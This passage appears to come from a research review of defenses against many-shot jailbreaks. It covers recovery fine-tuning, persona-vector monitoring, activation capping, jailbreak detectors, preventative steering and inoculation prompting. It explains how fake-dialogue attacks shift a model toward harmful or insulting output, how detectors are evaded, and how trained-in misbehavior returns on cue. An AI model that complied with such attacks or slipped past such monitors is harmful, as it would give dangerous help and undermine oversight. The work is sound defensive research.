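The length of the training attacks may matter at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 demonstrations and tested with up to 30, so most of their curve covers attacks longer than any the model had trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 49 demonstrations for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested with no more than 48. Their flat slopes therefore show that a model can resist attacks of the lengths it has trained on, but not that it would resist longer ones, and the decline on the first set of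 requests suggests that it might not. Ackerman and Panickssery propose training on longer attacks if this turns out to be a problem. That might work for a window of 128,000 tokens, but it abandons the goal of a defense that holds at any length.

The amount of training is an unlikely explanation. The supervised run by Anil and colleagues covered about a billion tokens, while 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each come to no more than 33 million.

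The results for tag changes also conflict. Unusual tags made the attack slightly stronger, if anything, in Claude 2.0, but nearly eliminated its effect on harmful requests in Llama. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that Llama may be too small to make sense of unfamiliar tags, so stripping would help less on larger models. But Llama still produced insults in most of its replies to insult attacks with these tags, so it made some sense of them. Perhaps it followed the invented dialogue in both cases, and its refusal training prevented harmful replies only when the dialogue was full of requests it had learned to refuse.

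The evidence on one side comes from a single small model and on the other from models in the Claude 2.0 family, so nobody can tell which difference was decisive. An experiment on one model could vary the fake tags and the length of the training attacks separately, then test attacks much longer than any in training.

### A better rule or a steadier persona

One could read the success of the fine-tuning as support for the task account. If demonstrations teach a rule, then examples of recovery teach an exception, which is not to continue the pattern when the assistant's earlier replies were harmful or rude. The model could still learn the pattern of ones and zeros, so it can't have stopped following demonstrations in general. The reversed slope on the second set of requests also fits this reading, because more bad examples would make it clearer that the exception applies.

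The same training data could equally well make the persona more stable. Every attack in it shows at least eight bad replies followed by a good one, so a model would learn that an assistant's past rudeness is weak evidence of how it will speak next. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, this would be a lower γ for the concept "the speaker is hostile". The model can still label ones and zeros, but that isn't evidence against this explanation, because the labeling test doesn't involve a character.

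One further experiment gives some support to the persona account, or at least to the idea that it matters who is speaking. Ackerman and Panickssery also tried computing the loss on the fake assistant's replies, so the model learned to predict the harmful answers in the invented dialogue and, in the same example, to give a good answer in its own turn. They hoped this would sharpen its distinction between the real assistant and the fake one, and it flattened the slopes remarkably well. They abandoned the method because the model might also have been learning the harmful behavior. The result would be hard to explain if the demonstrations only taught a rule, because this version gave the model more practice at the rule. But the model could have learned a more specific rule, such as "answer badly after these tags and well after those".

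He and colleagues offer some independent evidence that practice at recovering works for both kinds of misbehavior. Besides the models that cheated when a hint was present, which had in effect learned a narrow rule, they trained others on insecure code until those models gave harmful answers to many kinds of open questions. They then used PEARL, a method that makes a model continue from partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on good answers alone.

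To see how long the correction lasted, He and colleagues trained the corrected models on the original bad data again. In GPT-OSS-20B, 18,000 more examples of insecure code brought the rate of misaligned answers back up to 14.8% in the model corrected with ordinary fine-tuning, but the rate stayed below 2% in the model corrected with PEARL. PEARL's advantage was smaller for the narrow rule. After 2,000 more examples of cheating, the hint misled the PEARL model 21.8% of the time and the ordinary fine-tuned model 35.5% of the time, and in Qwen3-4B ordinary fine-tuning held up better. They suggest that training on good answers can correct a narrow behavior directly when the developer knows what triggers it, whereas recovery training helps most with behavior that has no clear trigger.

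That would give a developer a reason to care about the mechanism. If many-shot attacks teach a narrow rule, training on a modest set of refusals to them might be enough, but if they change the persona, the model may need practice recovering from many different bad starts. However, these models learned to misbehave through changes to their weights, and He and colleagues tried to bring the behavior back with more training, not with demonstrations in a prompt. Their comparison also only partly matches the fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery, in which the model recovers after a bad history but always starts its own answer afresh.

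Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on harmful requests and insults together, so their results can't show whether resistance to one carries over to the other. A researcher could test this by training only on recoveries from harmful requests and then running the insult attack. If the model had learned an exception for requests it should refuse, the insult attack should still work, because a harmless question about boiling an egg gives it nothing to refuse. If the training had made the assistant's character harder to dislodge, the model should stay polite.

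## Monitoring the persona and holding it in place

Fine-tuning changes a model before anyone attacks it, but a developer can also intervene while the model is processing a prompt. If harmful demonstrations shift the model's persona, the shift should appear in its activations. Software could detect it there and either stop the conversation or push the activations back to normal. This approach depends more on the persona account than filters or fine-tuning do. If the task account is right, the monitor may detect nothing unusual, and correcting the persona may not stop the attack.

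### Finding a persona in the activations

To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers ask a model the same questions under two instructions, one to flatter the user and one not to, and compare the activations. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, calculate the persona vector v as:

v = (mean of h(x) over D⁺) − (mean of h(x) over D⁻)

D⁺ contains the answers that show the trait and D⁻ the answers that don't. For each answer x, h(x) is the activation at one layer, averaged over the answer's tokens.

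Software can then monitor the trait by projecting the model's current activation onto v, which measures how far the activation lies in that direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that this can be done after the model has processed the whole prompt but before it generates anything. In a many-shot attack, all the demonstrations have had their effect by then, but the model hasn't yet written a harmful answer.

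The projection tracks behavior in at least some models. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B to behave maliciously only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The further the model's activations lay in the "evil" direction, the more malicious its answers were, and both measures stayed near their normal levels without the trigger. But this is a correlation in a model that had learned the persona in training. Demonstrations in a prompt might produce a weaker or different signal.

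A monitor for one trait could also miss others. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned two models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, then sent each version 100 malicious requests in prompts that suited its character. The evil versions gave usable harmful help 76% and 81% of the time, and the sycophantic versions did so 56% and 45% of the time. The original models almost never did. An assistant that grants two hundred dangerous requests in a row may seem more eager to please than malicious, so a developer would need to monitor the directions for several traits.

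Some of those directions are hard to obtain. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract vectors for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B refused to write evil answers, which left D⁺ empty, so they had to extract the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and transfer it back. They also classed four of the other 18 general personality traits as intractable in GPT-OSS-20B, but none in Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B also refused nearly all of Dai and Patel's many-shot prompts, so the standard method may work worst on the models least vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks.

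Correcting several traits at once could be harder than monitoring them. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along two trait directions at once, some pairs of traits interfered, and both came out weaker than when each was steered alone.

### The Assistant Axis

A developer may not know in advance which character an attacker will try to bring out. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, avoid this problem by measuring how far a model has moved from its usual character, whatever it has moved toward. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and found the axis as follows:

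1. They chose 275 roles, including consultant, pirate, ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts that assign each role.
2. They asked the model 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another language model judged how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't play it.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
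5. They collected answers from the model in its default character, averaged those activations too, and subtracted the mean of the vectors for fully played roles.

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means, like a persona vector, but it compares the default assistant with many other characters. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default persona.

In all three models, the direction along which the role vectors differed most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants, and it was close to the Assistant Axis. The default assistant was almost at one end of this direction, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Similarity to the assistant therefore seems to be a major way these models distinguish characters, although a different list of roles might have given a different result.

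The axis also affects models that have only been pretrained. When Lu and colleagues steered two such models toward the assistant end, the models more often completed a sentence about their job with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant. This supports one premise of the persona account, that the assistant is partly built from human characters the model learned before safety training.

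To test whether a model's position on the axis predicts harm, the researchers wrote two-turn conversations. The first turn assigned one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question. The second made a harmful request, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack. They combined 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful requests, and compared the model's position during its first answer with how often it gave a harmful second answer.

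Models that had moved further from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Much of the rest depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Positions near the assistant end very rarely led to harm, so in this experiment a normal reading predicted safety fairly well, and better than an abnormal reading predicted danger.

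A monitor would also raise alarms when nobody was attacking the model. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near their default persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's consciousness. Some of those alarms would be useful. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user who was expressing suicidal thoughts.

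### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues used the axis to hold the persona in place with a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, it applies the rule:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is a threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum, keeping the projection from falling below τ. Suppose v has length 1, the projection is 2 and τ is 5. Then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the rule adds 3v to the activation and raises its projection to 5. If the projection were 7, min(7 − 5, 0) would be 0 and the activation wouldn't change.

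Capping adds whatever is missing from the projection, so the correction grows if the demonstrations push the model further from its default persona. Fixed steering only delays the crossover point, but capping could in principle work at any prompt length, provided the attack depends on lowering this one projection.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections for their default and role-playing answers, which was roughly the average for default answers. Many ordinary answers probably fall below that value, so capping would adjust them too. They applied the rule at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They didn't report capping results for Gemma.

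They tested it on 1,100 prompts from a set of persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play someone likely to comply. Without any defense, these prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the jailbreak.

Capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. The models didn't have to refuse more requests across the board. In an earlier test that steered models toward the assistant end, they mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. When a supposed eco-extremist asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, for example, Llama suggested a boycott.

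The remaining risk is large, however, because about 26% to 35% of attacks would still succeed after a 60% reduction from the rates above. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold that gave the best results on these tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new attacks. None of the three models was a frontier system, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the experiments.

Holding the persona steady might help even against attacks that don't assign the model a role. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) examined an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a request. The model's vulnerability depended more on its persona when it received the attack than on whether the attacker had optimized the string for that persona.

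### From assigned roles to demonstrations

The jailbreaks in the capping experiment assign the model a character. If the persona account is right, a model given a many-shot jailbreak has to infer the character from the demonstrated answers instead. There appears to be no published test of activation capping on many-shot jailbreaks, and the drift experiments give a reason to doubt that the capping results would carry over.

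In those experiments, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations and well-defined tasks kept the model near its default persona.

Such requests could even restore the persona. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's projection started far below normal. The user later asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader might do research, and the projection rose back into the default range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

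A many-shot attack with misuse requests consists largely of how-to questions and detailed answers. If this form keeps a model near its default persona, a monitor on the Assistant Axis might not flag the prompt or the final request. Capping would then do little, because the projection would already be above the threshold. This is an inference, since the how-to requests in the experiments were harmless. The projection was low while Qwen gave unethical information in the insider-trading conversation, which suggests that content matters too. But Qwen was also playing an assigned role, which could explain the low projection.

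The insult attack might be easier to detect. Lu and colleagues compared the default assistant with 240 character traits, and the traits least like Llama's default included sarcastic, petty, irreverent and flippant. Two hundred sneering replies should therefore move the model away from the default assistant. A monitor could flag a model for mocking a harmless question but miss one that explains how to make a weapon.

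Monitoring the model's position on the assistant axis might miss the second assistant even if the persona account is right. Consultants and analysts are close to the assistant end of the axis, and a polite consultant who is indifferent to the consequences might be there too. A normal reading during a successful attack would therefore be evidence against a shift toward an obviously strange or hostile character, but it wouldn't rule out a change of persona.

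Researchers could check this by recording the projection just before the reply, with between 0 and 256 demonstrations in the prompt. They would need to compare demonstrations made of harmful how-to answers, harmless how-to answers of the same length, and insults. If only the insults and the harmful answers lowered the projection, a monitor could use it to detect attacks. The threshold would need recalibrating first, because Lu and colleagues set theirs using the model's own answers, whereas an attacker writes the assistant's lines in a many-shot prompt.

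Chen and colleagues found that a model's representation of a harmful request drifts as demonstrations accumulate, and a monitor could also look for this drift. It could process the final request twice, once alone and once after the demonstrations, and flag a large difference between the two representations. This check wouldn't depend on whether the demonstrations taught a rule or changed the persona. It might raise false alarms, though, since a long harmless conversation could also change how the model represents the last message.

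### Steering against many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery describe in an appendix to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* how they tried steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during actual many-shot attacks. They hoped the model would treat the bad replies in the prompt as text written by a user, who might be trying to trick it, not as its own words.

They used three vectors. One came from their earlier work on how a model recognizes its own writing. Another came from the difference between Llama's activations on user tags and on assistant tags, and the last from the difference between its activations on text inside user turns and inside assistant turns. They tried adding these vectors to both prompt and reply tokens, at many layers and strengths. Every attempt either had too little effect to reduce the jailbreaks or disrupted the model's normal use of its context along with the attack.

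The researchers thought the model might be treating the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so they trained it to use them. In one exercise, they gave Llama a list of random tokens, half marked with the user vector and half with the assistant vector, and told it to repeat only the assistant's tokens. Llama learned to do this perfectly, but that didn't help it refuse many-shot attacks. Adding vectors during fine-tuning never reliably worked better than fine-tuning alone.

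We can learn little from these failures about steering a character, because the vectors represented who had written a passage, while the persona account is about what kind of speaker the assistant is. A model could correctly represent that a user wrote the fake dialogue and still continue it in the voice of a hostile assistant.

Bigelow and colleagues had more success on the same model with directions that do represent character. But they built each direction from the same kind of yes-or-no answers they used in the demonstrations, an advantage a developer wouldn't have. An obvious next experiment is to use a general character direction, such as the Assistant Axis, against the misuse and insult attacks on which Ackerman and Panickssery failed.

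### Steering over long prompts

A safety instruction at the start of a long prompt might also have less influence when fifty pages of other text separate it from the request, whereas steering applies at every token. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared the two methods in *Constitutional adapters*.

They first used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 documents in which an AI follows the principles in Anthropic's constitution for its models. They generated a similar set from a handbook with no ethical content, about careful work. They then trained two small add-ons for another model, one on each set, and subtracted the effect of the second from that of the first. The subtraction should remove whatever the two sets have in common, such as their style, and keep the ethical content.

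One of their add-ons steers each activation according to the rule:

h ← h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·v

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The parameters w and b determine when to steer, v is the steering direction, and α sets the strength. Activation capping is a special case of this rule, with w = −v, b = τ and α = 1. Lu and colleagues chose the direction and threshold themselves, but Lowet and Kurzeja learned them through training.

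The main experiments, on Qwen3.5-4B, used increasing amounts of text from old books to separate the safety instruction from a jailbreak. The instruction worked well in short prompts but became less effective as the text grew longer, until the model did worse than with no instruction. The add-ons trained on the constitution kept working, and so did a simpler method that steers toward refusal.

The add-ons were also better than instructions against two attacks that build up over several turns. Combined with the subtraction, they increased the failure rate of attacks by about 30 percentage points, more than three times as much as steering toward refusal did. The protection also made the model refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in tests of excessive caution. The model got worse at coding and using tools, but its knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

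These results remove the worry that steering against many-shot attacks might fade in a long prompt. They don't remove the more serious worry that each harmful demonstration gives the model more evidence that the assistant complies with harmful requests. Pages from a novel push the safety instruction further away without adding such evidence. The attacks over several turns are a closer comparison because the model's earlier answers stay in the context, but the main tests didn't include many-shot prompts.

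Lowet and Kurzeja can also vary α while the model is running. A provider could use weak steering in most conversations and increase it when a monitor flags one, so that only users in flagged conversations face the extra refusals. This would help against many-shot attacks only if the monitor flagged them.

### Detectors trained on jailbreaks

A monitor can detect jailbreaks without looking for a persona. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, recorded a model's activations on many labeled prompts, compressed them into 20 numbers per prompt at each layer, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The classifier could separate the two even in early layers, and it did so in eight models with different designs and training.

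They turned this into a defense by skipping layers. When a new prompt arrives, the classifier estimates at each layer how likely the prompt is to be a jailbreak. If the estimate is above 0.7, the model skips that layer's output. In a test, the method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 benign answers intact.

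The comparison with activation capping is rough. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% and left the models able to give useful ones, whereas Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the model produced broken or repetitive text. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training so that they could attribute any protection to their method, so the test doesn't show how much the method would add to a model that still has it. The training and test jailbreaks came from related collections, and new kinds of attack would be a harder test.

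The 6 benign prompts that the method disrupted could be a bigger problem than the 22 jailbreaks it missed. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the method would disrupt about 60 benign conversations for every attack it received. By comparison, Anthropic's latest exchange classifiers flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that attackers who know how detectors of this type work have also defeated several of them with prompts designed to evade detection.

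A detector trained on jailbreaks has one clear advantage over a persona monitor against many-shot attacks, which is that a developer can train it on many-shot prompts without knowing why they work. Kadali and Papalexakis describe their data as mostly instructions to adopt a persona or ignore safety rules, so their detector may not recognize a long series of demonstrations. If it were retrained on many-shot attacks, the new data would also need harmless prompts with just as many examples. Otherwise the detector might learn to recognize the length or repeated format, and flag a harmless prompt that contains two hundred film reviews.

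Most of the 22 jailbreaks that the detector missed told the model to take on a persona, often repeating the instruction throughout the prompt. Lu and colleagues designed activation capping for such attacks, so combining it with the detector might give more protection than either method alone. The combination could stop a many-shot attack only if the demonstrations produce a signal that at least one of the methods can detect.

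## Preventative steering during training

Activation capping has to run on every prompt. In preventative steering, a developer instead adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it.

### Adding a trait to keep the model from learning it

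Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on conversations that contain some cruel replies. It wants the model to learn the useful content but not the cruelty. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, apply the method as follows:

1. They extract the model's persona vector v for evil.
2. During fine-tuning, they replace the hidden state h at one layer with h + εv at every token, where ε sets the strength.
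3. Training adjusts the weights as usual to make the answers in the data more likely.
4. After training, they remove the vector.

Training can make cruel answers more likely by changing the weights so that the activations move toward v. Adding v during training already moves the activations in that direction, so changing the weights does less to make those answers more likely.

In a simplified, invented example, cruel answers are most likely when the projection onto v is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would tend to raise the projection by 4. If the vector adds 4 during training, the weights don't need to change to raise the projection. If it adds 6, training tends to lower the model's own contribution from 1 to −1, so the model ends up less cruel than it started.

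Grant and colleagues saw signs of this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the start of training, evil answers pushed the activations slightly toward the evil vector without steering and slightly away from it with steering. After training, the steered model's activations were less far along the evil direction than the original model's.

Steering also made the model's behavior less evil, but didn't fully prevent the change. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 91.7 for evil after ordinary fine-tuning on intensely evil answers and 33.3 after fine-tuning with steering at strength 2. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, so the reduction depends on the vector's direction.

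The usual explanation is that the vector "explains away" the trait in the data. If so, steering should also reduce the model's error in predicting evil answers, but it did so only at strengths up to 1. At strength 2 the error was higher than without steering, yet the protection kept improving up to strength 9. Grant and colleagues also removed the part of the training signal along the evil direction, which weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it. So the overshoot is probably only part of the explanation.

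Strong steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. When the evil answers were all in capital letters, steering at strength 2 cut the model's use of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. The loss was smaller in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, where Chen and Arditi (2025) taught a model 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering kept hallucination at its original level, and accuracy reached 79%. Steering the ordinarily fine-tuned model after training to get the same hallucination level reduced its accuracy to 37%.

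Chen and Arditi write that a model trained on insecure code might learn either to write code with vulnerabilities or to be the kind of assistant that deceives users. These possibilities resemble the task and persona accounts, except that here training changes the model's weights.

### The gap between fine-tuning and a prompt

A many-shot jailbreak works through the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. By the time an attacker sends two hundred harmful exchanges, training is over and the developer has removed the steering vector. So even if preventative steering kept training from making the model cruel, the model may still become cruel when its prompt contains many cruel examples.

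Preventative steering would help only if the attack works at least partly by shifting the model's persona, in a direction the developer found in advance. Fine-tuning would also have to leave the model harder to shift. If it only lowered the model's prior on the harmful persona, the attack would still work with more examples.

Preventative steering can probably lower the prior. Grant and colleagues made a model evil, then trained it further on evil answers. With preventative steering, it scored 61 points lower than it did after the same training without a defense. But they didn't test whether examples in a prompt could bring the trait back.

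A developer could use the method in two ways. One is to keep later fine-tuning from lowering the model's resistance. In the earlier invented example, careless fine-tuning that raised the prior from −6 to −3 would lower the crossover from 36 demonstrations to 9. If the vector blocked the change that weakened the model, preventative steering might keep the crossover near 36, whichever account of the attack is right.

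This use requires control over the fine-tuning. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service could add the vector itself, but someone who downloads an open model might not. Protection from an earlier round of training might not last. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a different kind of steering into the weights of five models to suppress refusals. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the effect on average, although only about 0.1% of its examples were refusals. A run of reinforcement learning on other data undid only 2%. A developer would need to retest a model after each round.

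The other use is to steer the model while training it on many-shot prompts. This might make it safer to train on the fake assistant's bad replies, which Ackerman and Panickssery gave up doing because the model might learn to misbehave. A developer could try adding an "evil" or "compliant" vector while the model learns those replies, and removing it for the final, good reply.

Leaving the vector on during the good reply would instead train the model to behave well after a shift toward a bad persona. This is closer to latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behavior and trains it to behave well anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that a version of this method gave the best average protection against five attacks, one of which combined many-shot prompts with optimized strings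 of characters. If the persona account is right, this training looks better suited to many-shot attacks than preventative steering, because it prepares the model for the shift that the demonstrations would cause.

Nobody appears to have published a test of preventative steering on many-shot jailbreaks in either form.

### What happens to refusals

The closest evidence on the first use comes from Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on answers that were either sycophantic or full of hallucinations, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 (no steering) to 3. They measured how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

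| Vector | Model | HarmBench attack success, strength 0 → 3 | Trait score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

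The hallucination vector did far more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Most of the improvement in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. However, the trait scores started between 89% and 100%, and scores that close to the maximum may hide some change in the trait. Llama was safest at strength 2.25, with an attack success rate of 14.5%, and became less safe with stronger steering.

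The high rates at strength 0 suggest that training on hallucinations weakened the models' refusals, and Tang and colleagues think much of the steering's effect may have come from counteracting this. If so, the result supports using the method to protect a model during later fine-tuning. But they didn't measure attack success in the original models, so it isn't clear how much of the original resistance the steering preserved.

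Results differed across benchmarks, so a developer who ran only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a model's safety. With the hallucination vector, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, even when their HarmBench rates were close to zero. With the sycophancy vector, Llama complied with more HarmBench requests but fewer XSTest ones. Qwen2.5-14B ended where it began on HarmBench, improved from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, and got worse on XSTest, from 42% to 59%.

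Tang and colleagues state that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths. Their ranges for the Qwen models fit this (69.6–70.3% and 74.7–76.2%), but Llama's range of 58.0–62.9% spans 4.9 points. This would be consistent with the 2.1-point limit if Llama's range combined the sycophancy and hallucination models, which had different training data.

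Each result comes from a single training run, so the small shifts with the sycophancy vector could be chance. The drops with the hallucination vector are large and occurred in all three models, so they are unlikely to be chance. None of the tests used a many-shot attack, which can succeed even on a model that refuses direct requests.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can get a similar effect by adding an instruction to the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. After training, the model answered in English when that instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. They also used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent most of the emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, including one of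 insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. Grant and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation better for inoculation prompting than for preventative steering, because the prompts did reduce the model's error on evil answers.

Preventative steering can remove much of a trait the model already has, while inoculation prompting removes little. Neither method was always better at preventing a new trait. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grant and colleagues measured an evil score of 55.8 after preventative steering and 0.9 after inoculation prompting.

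An inoculation prompt has to bring out the trait before training starts, but a safety-trained model may refuse to show it. Many-shot jailbreaks have to overcome the same refusal. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) tested three cases in which prompts couldn't reliably elicit the trait, including hate speech from a model trained to refuse it. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three cases.

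### Misbehavior that waits for a cue

A model can pass its safety tests after such training and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports this after three common interventions: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

In the first case, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as one from a user bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In the second case, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers became very rare, but were still about ten times as common when the prompt asked for a reply formatted as code.

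Inoculation prompting left stronger cues. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven gave that name at most 1% of the time. Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

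Dubiński and colleagues found weaker effects when a model trained on answers it had written itself, or on data that included step-by-step reasoning. This may partly explain why Anthropic researchers reported good results with inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning.

The cues in these experiments were system prompts, answer formats and themed questions. Demonstrations could plausibly work as cues too. A prompt containing a hundred fish recipes, each with a poisonous ingredient, would resemble the training data more closely than one mention of a fishing trip. An attacker who knew what sort of bad data a model had been trained on could write demonstrations to match.

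If developers trained on many-shot attacks with an inoculation prompt or a vector, the risk would be greater, because the attack would resemble the training context. They could reduce the risk by also training on many-shot prompts followed by good answers, without the inoculation prompt or vector. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) similarly trains on some clean examples, under prompts that don't elicit the bad trait, to narrow the cues that still trigger it after inoculation prompting. Replacing the words of an inoculation prompt with an invented token doesn't seem to be enough, since *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that English synonyms for its token often still brought out the misbehavior.

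Preventative steering leaves no sentence for an attacker to repeat, but the vector might still act as a cue. During training, the model learns to give bad answers while its activations are shifted toward a bad persona. If the persona account is right, many-shot demonstrations cause a similar shift, so they might partly restore the conditions under which the model learned those answers. Riché and colleagues trained a small set of weights to produce the trait, attached it during fine-tuning and then discarded it. This avoided the cues they tested for, but demonstrations might still recreate the weights' effect on the activations.

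Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same bad data, with and without preventative steering, and then giving both copies and the original model between 0 and 256 demonstrations. Some demonstrations should resemble the training data, and others should show unrelated harms. If the steered copy behaved well without demonstrations but misbehaved after one or two that resembled its training data, much sooner than the original model did, the demonstrations would probably be acting as a cue. A slow rise in misbehavior, similar for both kinds of demonstration, would look more like ordinary in-context learning.

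## What each defense costs ordinary learning from examples

Someone who pastes fifty labeled examples into a prompt wants the model to follow them, and so does an attacker who pastes in fifty harmful ones. A defense that weakens the effect of the second prompt may also weaken the first. How much this matters to honest users depends on what their examples are for. Four uses cover most of the range:

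1. Familiar mapping: the examples pair English sentences with French ones, and the model already knows how to translate.
2. Arbitrary mapping: a bank sorts customer messages into numbered categories, and only the examples reveal that 17 means a lost card.
3. Moderation: a forum's staff show the model abusive and harmless posts, each marked "remove" or "keep".
4. Voice or character: a novelist pastes in a villain's dialogue and asks for more, or a shop wants its replies to sound like a pirate's.

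The two accounts of the attack suggest which ordinary uses each defense will harm. A defense that makes the model follow demonstrated rules less closely should do the most damage to arbitrary mappings, which the model can learn only from the examples, and to moderation, where the examples contain harmful text. A defense that keeps the model's persona fixed should mainly affect uses where the examples show a voice or character to adopt.

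Translation should be fairly safe either way, because the model gets little from the examples. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested eleven open models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily with more examples, while translation showed no clear trend.

### The cost in the crossover formula

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much defenses impair ordinary learning from examples. Suppose a benign task has b = −2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 (again invented values). The demonstrated behavior becomes more likely than the default after (2/1)² = 4 examples, compared with 36 for the harmful behavior in the earlier example. The table shows how several defenses would change this threshold and the probability of the behavior the user wants after 10 and 50 examples.

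| Defense | Crossover | With 10 examples | With 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 76% | 99% |
| Filter that wrongly removes 5% of examples | 4.2 | 75% | 99% |
| Steering along an unrelated direction | 4 | 76% | 99% |
| γ halved for all tasks | 16 | 40% | 82% |
| Steering worth −3 against a character the user wants | 25 | 14% | 89% |

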